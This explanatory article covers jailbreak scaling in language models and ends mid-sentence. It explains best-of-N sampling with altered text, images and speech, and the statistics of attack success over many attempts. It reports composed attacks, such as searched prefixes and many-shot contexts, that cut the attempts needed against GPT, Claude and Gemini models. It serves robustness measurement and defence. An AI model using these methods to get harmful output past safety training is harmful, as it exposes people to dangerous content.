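# How combining jailbreak methods reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs

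## Jailbreaks, repeated attempts and attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give a response its developer trained it not to give. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude first train a model on a large body of text and then train it further for safety. The aim, according to *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026), is a model that obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones, such as requests for help with cybercrime or biological weapons. Safety training makes refusal very likely but not certain, so a person who asks for something forbidden thousands of times, with small changes of spelling, may eventually get an answer. The number of attempts this takes is one measure of how well the safety training works.

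An attempt is one prompt sent to the model and one judged response, so a conversation with five user messages counts as five attempts.

### Why the same request gets different responses

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, at lower values it draws the likely tokens more often, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. Early tokens matter because a response that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. The per-request success probability is the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds. If a model refuses a request 99 times in 100, that probability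 is 1%.

Hosted models' responses vary even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally leads to a different token.

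*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often such randomness changes the outcome of a harmful request. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A second model labelled every response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Across the five seeds at a single temperature, it changed for 5 to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and 13 to 24% at temperature 1. These figures overstate the instability on plainly dangerous requests, because some changes were labelling errors and labels changed far more often for requests for copyrighted text than for any other kind. Even so, the results show that testing each request once is a poor way to predict what a persistent user will see.

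### What an attacker sees and what a tester counts

Most work on repeated attempts assumes a black-box attacker, who can only send inputs and read outputs. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) specifies that this attacker cannot see the model's internal workings, the scores behind its token probabilities, or the gradients that would show which change to the input would help most. The attacker may submit the same request up to N times and needs one success. An ordinary customer of a hosted model is in roughly this position.

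To measure an attacker's chances of success, testers run each of a fixed set of harmful requests through three stages. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalises these stages. An attacker turns the request into a prompt, the target model responds, and a judge, either a person or another model, marks the response 1 if it counts as harmful and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate after one attempt, ASR@1, is the share of requests for which a single attempt is marked 1. ASR@N is the share for which at least one of N attempts is marked 1. The failure rate at N is 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail.

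ASR@N is the share of requests that get at least one harmful response in N attempts, regardless of how many of the responses are harmful. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests ten times each and gets 20 harmful responses out of 1,000, an average success rate of 2% per attempt. ASR@10 is 2% if all 20 harmful responses come from two requests, but 20% if they come from 20 different requests.

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 0.01, where the chance rises from 1% after one attempt to about 60% after 90, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

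An attack with a lower success rate on one attempt can have a higher success rate over many. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model. Randomly changing the text of the request had a lower success rate on one attempt (ASR@1) than ADV-LLM, a more elaborate method, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

ASR@N is informative only if the attempts differ and the judge is reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that in one arm of their experiment they had repeatedly sent the same prompt to a model at temperature 0, so their hundred attempts amounted to one. They raised the temperature, ran everything again, and now recommend that testers count the distinct responses per request. The judge matters because the measured success rate depends on the judge as well as the model. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta,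 100 times each, ASR@100 was 100% according to one automated judge and 50% according to another.

### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., December 2024) is the best-known test of repeated attempts. Its simple procedure, Best-of-N sampling, applies an augmentation to a harmful request, which is a random surface change that keeps the meaning. For text, the augmentations alter capitalization, shuffle letters inside words and insert a few wrong characters, so the request looks badly typed but a person can still read it. The procedure sends the altered request and has a judge grade the response. If the attempt fails, the procedure tries a new random augmentation, without using any information from earlier failures, until an attempt succeeds or the N attempts run out.

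Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. They left out the copyright requests, which had proved so unstable in Larsen's experiment. They tried each request up to 10,000 times at temperature 1, for a maximum of 1.59 million attempts per model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the responses, and simple filters removed those that were very short or just repeated the request. The researchers then read every output that the grader had flagged as a possible jailbreak. They counted a response as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete, reasoning that fragments can also be misused.

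Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response to 1 of 159 requests (0.6%) when each was sent once, unaltered. After 10,000 augmented attempts, it had given harmful responses to 124 of them (78%). The attack success rate on GPT-4o reached 89%.

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
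| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

More than half of the successes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within the first 100 attempts, and the next 9,900 added 37 percentage points to the success rate. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of the successes came late. Hughes and colleagues had switched off Google's optional safety filter for the Gemini models, as they expected an attacker to do. They fitted a power law to the growth of the success rate.

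The values for smaller N are averages over simulated runs. Hughes and colleagues ran the attack once on each request, stopping at the first apparent success, and then resampled the recorded outcomes 100 times to estimate the results of shorter runs. If a human reader later overruled the grader, the request was counted as unbroken even though its remaining attempts had never been used. The success rates of some models, including Claude 3 Opus, therefore level off at high N because of this early stopping, not because of the models' safety.

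The procedure also worked against circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own output when its internal state turns towards harmful content. It succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 8B with this defence. With images of text in varied fonts and colours, the attack reached 56% on GPT-4o after 7,200 attempts. With altered recordings of speech, it reached 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) published the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they added that the attack also worked on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. In a LessWrong discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one of the researchers gave a success rate of 69.2% on the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o mini.

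Zhang and colleagues later repeated the text attack on three open models with no added defence, making 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. ASR@100 was 89% on Llama 3.1 8B, 92% on Qwen2.5 7B and 62% on Gemma 2 9B, while single attempts succeeded 11%, 17% and 4% of the time. If every request to Gemma had carried the same 4% chance, 100 attempts would have broken about 99% of them rather than 62%, so some requests must have been much harder than the average suggests.

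### Why altered requests get through

Hughes and colleagues tested three possible explanations for their results: the alterations, the randomness of sampling, and the discovery of prompts that work reliably.

Altering a request raises the success rate more than repeating it does. At temperature 1, the researchers compared 500 unaltered attempts at each request with 500 altered ones. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the altered attempts succeeded on about 24% of requests and the unaltered ones on about 7%. Across Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the altered attempts did 3.5 to 22 times as well. At temperature 0, repeating an unaltered request gained almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

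Temperature matters less. Hughes and colleagues reran the whole attack at temperature 0, where nearly all the variety has to come from the alterations. The final success rate fell by only 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus. The largest fall with text was on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost 27.7 points, more than half of its original 50%. The researchers call the differences surprisingly small, which fits most of the models better than it fits Gemini 1.5 Pro.

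In the third test, Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another 100 times. At temperature 1, text prompts produced a harmful response again only about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% on the two Gemini models to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever. The researchers found no pattern that distinguished successful alterations from failed ones, and they conclude that the attack exploits randomness rather than uncovering dependable weaknesses.

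That seems slightly too strong. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all 50 fresh attempts failed for two thirds of the requests, so a prompt that works again 46% of the time is much better than a typical new one. Some alterations evidently lower the model's resistance, even if nobody can identify them by looking.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) separates the chance involved in varying a request from the chance involved in sampling a response. Biroli drew 100 random variations of each request and sampled 300 responses to each variation to estimate its probability of success. These probabilities differed widely. A linear readout of the model's internal state, taken after the model had processed the altered request but before it began to respond, accounted for 69% of the variance between variations on held-out data. The measurements also suggest why temperature has a limited effect. One part of a model's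 resistance to a request stayed constant across five temperatures, and only the part that depends on the variation weakened as the temperature rose. Most of these experiments added noise to the model's numerical representation of the input, which a black-box attacker cannot do, but a check with altered characters showed the same structure.

### From one method to several

The models that Hughes and colleagues attacked date from 2024, and their successors resist known jailbreaks better. On the robustness scale of *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite that uses attacks other than best-of-N sampling, GPT-4o scores 51 out of 100 and GPT-5 scores 90, while Claude 3.5 scores 71 and Claude 4.5 scores 98. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every system tested was eventually jailbroken.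 Sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a study of Claude models up to Opus 4.6, also warns that the strongest adversaries can bypass deployed safeguards.

Only some developers publish results by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared developers' 2026 safety documents on prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic reported success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no such test for Gemini 3.

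Making ten thousand attempts at one request costs money, takes time and gives the provider many chances to notice. Attackers can reduce the number of attempts through composition, which means using two or more jailbreak methods in one attack. For example, automated search can find an optimized prefix, which is text placed before the request to make a harmful answer more likely. A many-shot context fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and multi-turn escalation moves towards the forbidden question in steps. The sample efficiency gain of composition is the number of attempts the plain attack needs to reach a given success rate, divided by the number the combined attack needs. In one trial by Hughes and colleagues, composition cut the attempts needed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to a few hundred.

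## Why success rises with the number of attempts

An attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to succeed because each attempt is another chance. Across a set of requests, the success rate rises slowly because an easy request may succeed within a few attempts, while a much harder one may still fail after thousands. How quickly the rate rises therefore depends on how many hard requests the set contains and how hard they are.

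### The power law and its forecasts

Hughes and colleagues summarised their best-of-N results with the formula

−log(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model. The left side is zero when the attack breaks every request, and it grows as the success rate falls. The constant b is the scaling exponent. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the left side by 10^(−b), whether the attacker goes from 10 attempts to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. This relationship is a power law, which forms a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

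For example, the success rates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts were 41%, 63% and 78%, which give −log(ASR) values of 0.89, 0.47 and 0.25. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplied −log(ASR) by about 0.53, so b is about 0.28. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives a b of about 0.38. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the failure rate, so the formula implies that the failure rate falls as a power of N.

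Hughes and colleagues found that b was similar for many models, but the value of a varied widely. The fit was not perfect, and on GPT-4o, for instance, success grew slightly faster than a power law predicts.

When fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, the formula predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech with an average error of 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech). The forecasts were accurate for some models with low final success rates, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but consistently too low for models with high ones.

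The researchers traced part of this shortfall to their simulation, which gave any request that had failed in all of the first 1,000 attempts a success probability of zero. In a second version, they gave these requests small random probabilities, between the lowest one they had observed and about a thirtieth of that. The error on text fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the forecasts for more resistant models were now too high, including by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro with images. A forecast depends heavily on how hard the remaining requests are, which is difficult to estimate from the first 1,000 attempts.

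### Averaging over unequal requests

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls exponentially with N because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p.

ASR@N averages over many requests, and this average behaves differently from the success rate for a single request. Suppose a test set has three equal groups of requests, with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The table shows the chance of at least one success for a request in each group, the average over the whole set, and the chance if every request had the average probability of 0.037.

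| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | ASR@N for the whole set | ASR@N if every p were 0.037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Both sets start at 3.7%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken 58% of the unequal set and 98% of the equal one.

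The growth slows because the easy requests succeed first, leaving the attacker with harder ones. In the example, a first attempt at a randomly chosen request succeeds 3.7% of the time. After 100 attempts at every request, the requests that have not yet succeeded come almost entirely from the two harder groups, and the next attempt at one of them succeeds only 0.36% of the time. The model's resistance to each request stays the same throughout.

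As a rule of thumb, N attempts succeed on most requests whose success probability per attempt is well above 1/N and on few of those well below it. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore mainly adds successes on requests with probabilities between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The curve of success rate against number of attempts largely reflects how difficulty varies across the test set.

Hughes and colleagues found good evidence that difficulty varies in this way. They ranked the 159 requests by the number of attempts each took and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order, so largely the same requests were hard for most models. The exception was the model with the circuit-breaking defence, whose correlations with the others were 0.3 to 0.5. The number of attempts needed was spread roughly evenly on a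 logarithmic scale, with no sharp division between easy and hard requests.

The number of attempts any one request takes is a poor measure of its difficulty because it depends so much on luck. At p = 0.01, the first success has about a 10% chance of coming within 10 attempts and a 10% chance of taking more than 229. Even on the same model, GPT-4o mini, rerunning the attack with different random seeds gave rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.86 between runs.

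### Where the power law comes from

Three groups of requests cannot produce a lasting power law. Once only the hardest group is left, the failure rate falls exponentially again. In the example, it drops from 12% at 1,000 attempts to about 0.002% at 10,000. For a power law to continue, the set must always contain some even harder requests.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) worked out exactly what mixture of difficulties produces this pattern. An earlier paper by Brown and colleagues, *Large Language Monkeys*, found the same pattern when language models made repeated attempts at mathematics and coding problems.

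Let f(p) describe how common requests with success probability p are. The average failure rate after N attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^N · f(p) over all values of p. When N is large, only requests with very small p still contribute, and for these (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). If f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) near zero, for some constant C, the integral comes to

failure rate ≈ C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

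where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and Γ(b) is just a number. Each request still fails exponentially, but the average falls as a power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law with exponent b, then f(p) must behave like p^(b−1) near zero.

The exponent b therefore measures how concentrated requests are near p = 0, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. At b = 1, requests are spread evenly near zero, and ten times as many attempts cut the number of requests that have not yet succeeded to a tenth. At b = 0.3, requests are much more concentrated near zero, and ten times as many attempts cut that number only to about half, because about half of the requests with p below 1 in 1,000 also have p below 1 in 10,000.

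Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account against Hughes and colleagues' jailbreak data and Brown and colleagues' data on mathematics problems. The failure curve for each request was exponential, as expected, but this may add little support because a curve calculated from a request's number of successes is almost exponential by construction. The distribution of success probabilities is more informative. It had the pile-up near zero that the account requires for every model that followed a power law, and lacked it for Llama 3 8B, the one model whose success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request to Llama 3 8B within the allowed attempts, so none was very hard. However, Hughes and colleagues reported a 94% success rate on their Llama 8B model after human review, so a few of those requests may have resisted the attack.

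Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why difficulty is distributed this way. One is that test designers aim for a range of difficulty, avoiding sets whose problems are all trivial or all impossible. The other is that researchers may pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern. If either is right, the power law depends partly on how people choose test requests, and a different set of requests could give the same model a different curve.

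### Forecasting a long attack from a short one

If the spread of difficulty determines the curve, a tester can estimate that spread from a short attack and calculate the result of a longer one. Feng and colleagues built their forecasting method, SABER, on this idea. They assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape. Near zero the curve behaves like p^(α−1), so α plays the part of b in the derivation above. For large N,

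failure rate ≈ C·N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

The failure rate falls faster when α is larger. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the failure rate by 0.43 when α = 0.37 and by 0.69 when α = 0.16. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means rapidly growing risk, but their formula implies the opposite.

To make a forecast, a tester sends each request n times and counts the successes. Standard statistical software finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The tester then multiplies the failure rate observed after n attempts by (n/N)^α to estimate the failure rate after N. Starting from an observed rate limits the error if the Beta distribution is only roughly right.

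Estimating each request's p only from its own successes and putting that value into 1 − (1 − p)^N gives wrong forecasts for hard requests. A request with p = 0.005 has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. Its estimated p would then be zero, implying that it can never be broken, yet 1,000 attempts would break it more than 99% of the time. The first forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the same reason. SABER avoids this error by treating the p of a request with no successes as probably small rather than zero.

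Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. The attacks were random text augmentation, ADV-LLM, which generates text to add to the request, and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests. The target models were GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. For each combination, the researchers made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests to establish the true success rates, then applied SABER to a random 100 of those attempts per request. Its predictions of ASR@1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive method.

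That average includes some easy cases. For ADV-LLM on Llama 3.1 8B, the true ASR@1,000 was 100% under one judge and 99% under the other, so even the naive method did well. Text augmentation on GPT-4.1 mini was harder to predict. Under one judge, the true figure was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the naive method 77.2%. Under the other judge, the true figure was 88.6% and SABER predicted 82.5%, its largest error. Errors also look smaller in success rates than in failure rates. Predicting 89.4% instead of 92.6% is only about three percentage points off, but it overstates the number of requests that still fail after 1,000 attempts by more than 40%.

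SABER needs little data to predict ASR@1,000. Its average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request instead of 100, and 1.3 points with 200. Cutting the test set from 159 requests to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. It failed in the other three because too many requests had success rates close to 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SABER underestimates the success rate more often than it overestimates it.

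Other work supports modelling difficulty directly instead of extending the success curve. When Schaeffer and colleagues estimated a known exponent from simulated data, fitting the distribution of success probabilities gave about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compares forecasting methods on coding problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Straight-line fits on logarithmic axes did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. (The formula of Hughes and colleagues can never exceed 100%, so these fits must have used a different kind of line.) The method of Schaeffer and colleagues did better, but its forecasts were consistently too low for large numbers of attempts. The most accurate method fitted a Beta distribution to the success counts, as SABER does, and also chose adaptively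 which problems to sample more.

None of these methods can show that a request is unbreakable. Both power laws imply that the success rate eventually approaches 100%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack might eventually break any request, but say that confirming this would take much longer runs. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which a fixed share of requests has a success probability of exactly zero, so the success rate levels off below 100%. Testing can hardly distinguish the two cases, because even a request that succeeds on average once in a million attempts has a 99% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row.

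### An exponent that rises with N

In September 2026, Biroli disputed that the exponent is constant. In his model, the success probability p follows a log-normal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve.

The two laws differ in how quickly very hard requests become rare. Under the Beta law, each tenfold drop in p eventually reduces the share of requests that are harder still by the same factor. Under the log-normal law, that factor keeps growing. About 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation above the average, 2.3% more than two and 0.13% more than three, so the first step reduces the share sevenfold and the second seventeenfold. A long attack therefore runs out of hard requests sooner than a power law predicts, and its failure rate falls faster and faster. For very large N, the exponent is roughly

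(log N − μ)/σ²

where μ is the average of −log p across the requests and σ is its standard deviation. The exponent never settles, but it rises slowly if the requests differ widely in difficulty.

Biroli tested the model on five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The longest attacks, with 10,000 attempts per request, were run only on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. The 400 requests came from AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests. Two automated judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, labelled the responses. The table shows the exponent of the failure rate for Qwen2.5 7B at different points along the curve. If the failure rate followed a power law, the exponent would be the same in every column.

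| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Granite Guardian | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, HarmBench classifier | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Log-normal law, HarmBench classifier | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Ten times as many attempts would remove about a quarter of the surviving requests at an exponent of 0.13 and more than three quarters at 0.65.

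Biroli then fitted all three laws to results for up to 100 variations of each request and tested their predictions for 100 to 10,000 variations. Depending on the model and judge, the log-normal law typically missed the failure rate by a factor of 1.05 to 1.2, the Beta law by 1.25 to 1.9 and the power law by 1.4 to 20. The factor of 20 comes from the 3B model as judged by Granite Guardian, and it deserves little weight because Granite Guardian often flagged harmless responses. When Biroli checked a sample of that model's responses by hand, only 14% of those Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, the log-normal law still did best on both models.

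Biroli also fitted the log-normal and Beta laws to a random half of the requests and used them to predict the other half. The log-normal law predicted better on both models under both judges. It also predicted better on a second set of 200 requests, from HarmBench, when Granite Guardian was the judge. Under stricter labels, so many requests survived that all three laws did about equally well.

These results are good evidence that the exponent can drift, but they don't test forecasting from few responses. Biroli's fit used 30,000 responses per request (300 for each of the 100 variations) to predict an attack of 10,000 attempts, whereas SABER used 100 to predict 1,000. The long attacks also added noise rather than altering text. Biroli's check with altered characters covered only 100 variations of each request, so it didn't test the drift over thousands of attempts.

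The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of ten, and a slowly rising exponent looks nearly constant over that range. On Qwen2.5 3B, Biroli himself found the Beta and log-normal laws equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. A rising exponent would also help explain why SABER tends to underestimate success.

In the figures from Hughes and colleagues, the exponent of the failure rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.20 between 100 and 1,000 attempts and 0.23 between 1,000 and 10,000. On GPT-4o it rose from 0.30 to 0.35. These increases could be drift, but they could also fit the Beta law, under which the exponent usually starts low and climbs towards its final value. For now, a constant exponent seems a reasonable approximation for predicting the results of ten times as many attempts. It seems risky for a hundred times as many,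 where it will probably underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

### What the fitted constants describe

Each exponent α describes one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values are not universal constants, and α varies across the 12 combinations in the table. The "LLM classifier" in the table is GPT-4.1 mini acting as the judge.

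| Attack | GPT-4.1 mini, HarmBench classifier | GPT-4.1 mini, LLM classifier | Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench classifier | Llama 3.1 8B, LLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Text augmentation | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The benefit of extra attempts can vary widely between target models. For ADV-LLM under the HarmBench classifier, ten times as many attempts would remove about 31% of the surviving requests on GPT-4.1 mini and 96% on Llama 3.1 8B, probably because this version of ADV-LLM was trained against the closely related Llama 3 8B. Jailbreak-R1 shows the opposite pattern, with a higher exponent on GPT-4.1 mini. A single exponent is therefore not a general measure of a model's robustness.

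The choice of judge also affects the results, even when the responses are identical. For text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B, α is 0.81 under one judge and 0.54 under the other. Biroli found a wider gap in success rates. On the same 12 million responses from Qwen2.5 3B, Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as harmful and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Under the stricter HarmBench classifier, the requests looked harder on average and varied more in difficulty, with σ rising from 0.55 to 1.16.

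The choice of requests has a similar effect. HarmBench sorts its requests into six subject categories. Under Granite Guardian, the typical success probability in Biroli's experiment ranged from about 2% in the hardest category to 7% in the easiest. A test set with more requests from the hardest category would have produced a different curve for the same model and attack.

Strengthening the attack changes the constants too. When Biroli doubled the amount of noise added to each request, the median success probability rose from 0.1% to 4.5%, and σ fell from 1.60 to 0.54, meaning that requests became more similar in how hard they were to break. An exponent measured for a plain attack may therefore be wrong for a stronger one, including one that combines two methods.

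## Adding an optimized prefix to repeated sampling

In plain best-of-N sampling, later attempts at a request are no more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker who could raise every attempt's chance of success from the start would need fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues tested this by adding a prefix to every request.

### How the search finds a prefix

The search builds on PAIR, an earlier attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model answers it. The new version, PrePAIR, rewrites only the text in front of the request. GPT-4o proposes a prefix, the software tries it with four requests, and a judge grades the target's responses. GPT-4o then receives the score, along with its earlier prefixes and their scores, and proposes another prefix. The loop ends when all four requests succeed or after 30 rounds. For speech, a synthetic voice reads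 the prefix aloud before the request. For images, the picture shows the prefix and the request together.

The search scores each prefix on several requests, so it favours text that changes how the model treats whatever follows over wording that suits only one request. An attacker can then reuse the prefix on new requests. Random alterations carry over much less well. When Hughes and colleagues applied 480 random sound alterations to every spoken request on two Gemini models, no single alteration worked on more than 4% of the requests. The best prefix worked on 76.7% of spoken requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash without any resampling.

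Most prefixes were far weaker than that. Text and speech searches on Gemini 1.5 Flash produced 164 prefixes that each worked on at least three of their four requests. The researchers then tried all of them on the full set of 159 HarmBench requests, and also on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Target | Average prefix | Best prefix | Highest rate when drawing a new prefix for each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, speech | 33.8% | 76.7% | 98.1% |
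| Gemini 1.5 Flash, text | 5.4% | 37.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, speech | 5.8% | 34.0% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text | 1.4% | 9.4% | 42.1% |

Success on three of four requests evidently predicted success on 159 poorly. The shortfall is partly due to luck, since a search that tries many prefixes on four requests will keep some that did well by chance. Prefixes that worked only in speech also contributed. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, 161 of the 164 prefixes did better with spoken requests than with written ones, and 44 succeeded on more than 10% of the spoken requests but none of the written ones. The researchers looked for an explanation in the length, wording and content of the prefixes and found none. Prefixes that did well on Flash also tended to do well on Pro, with a correlation of 0.50 for speech.

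The last column of the table shows a different kind of repeated sampling, in which each attempt uses a new prefix instead of a new random alteration. With only 164 prefixes, this succeeded on 57.9% of written requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Random alterations alone needed 6,000 attempts to reach that rate. The main experiment used one prefix for each model and type of input, so it did not take advantage of this variety.

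### A many-shot prefix for Claude

The search found no text prefixes that worked on Claude models, so Hughes and colleagues used a many-shot context of 100 example exchanges as the prefix. Many-shot attacks also follow a power law, in the number of examples. The researchers collected the examples by running plain best-of-N sampling on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini and keeping the harmful responses. The requests came from AdvBench, excluding any that overlapped with HarmBench, so the prefix contained no answers to the test requests.

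The many-shot prefix alone jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10 of the 159 requests (6.3%). Without the prefix, a single unaltered attempt at each request succeeded on only one. Testing the prefix only on its own would therefore show a real but small effect.

The combined attack places the prefix before the request and randomly alters both. With the many-shot prefix, it also shuffles the order of the examples, so each attempt gives the model a slightly different context.

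### Results for text, images and speech

Hughes and colleagues gave the plain and combined attacks 6,000 attempts each per request, so the plain attack's success rates below are slightly lower than those they reported for 10,000 attempts. The last two columns show how many attempts the combined attack needed to match the plain attack's final rate, and the resulting gain in sample efficiency.

| Input and model | Plain attack | With prefix | Attempts with prefix to match plain attack | Gain |
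|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2% | 89.2% | 218 | 28 |
| Text, GPT-4o | 86.2% | 96.9% | 149 | 40 |
| Text, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.7% | 56.6% | 353 | 17 |
| Text, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.9% | 93.7% | 71 | 85 |
| Images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.6% | 70.3% | 353 | 17 |
| Images, GPT-4o | 54.1% | 81.8% | 327 | 18 |
| Images, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 100% | 3 | 2,000 |
| Speech, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1% | 87.4% | 31 | 194 |
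| Speech, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.4% | 94.3% | 24 | 250 |

The prefix helped in every case, but by different amounts. With text, the number of requests that still failed after 6,000 attempts fell from 22 to 5 on GPT-4o and from 41 to 17 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 88 to 69 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Prefixes used alone had also worked on fewer text requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro than with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

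With few attempts, the combined attack's advantage over plain sampling is larger than the final success rates suggest. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain sampling succeeded on 50% of the requests after 250 attempts, while the combined attack succeeded on 74% after 218. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, plain sampling succeeded on 18% after 100 attempts and the combined attack on 58% after 71.

For the image attack, the researchers fixed the size, thickness and position of the lettering so that the prompt would still fit with the prefix added, whereas the plain attack varies these at random. Some of the improvement on images may therefore come from text that was easier for the model to read. But on Gemini 1.5 Flash, where three attempts with the prefix matched 6,000 in the plain attack, the prefix must have caused nearly all of the improvement. The speech results cover only the two Gemini models, because running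 the combined attack on GPT-4o's voice interface would have cost too much.

### Computing the gain

If N(s) is the number of attempts an attack needs to reach success rate s, then

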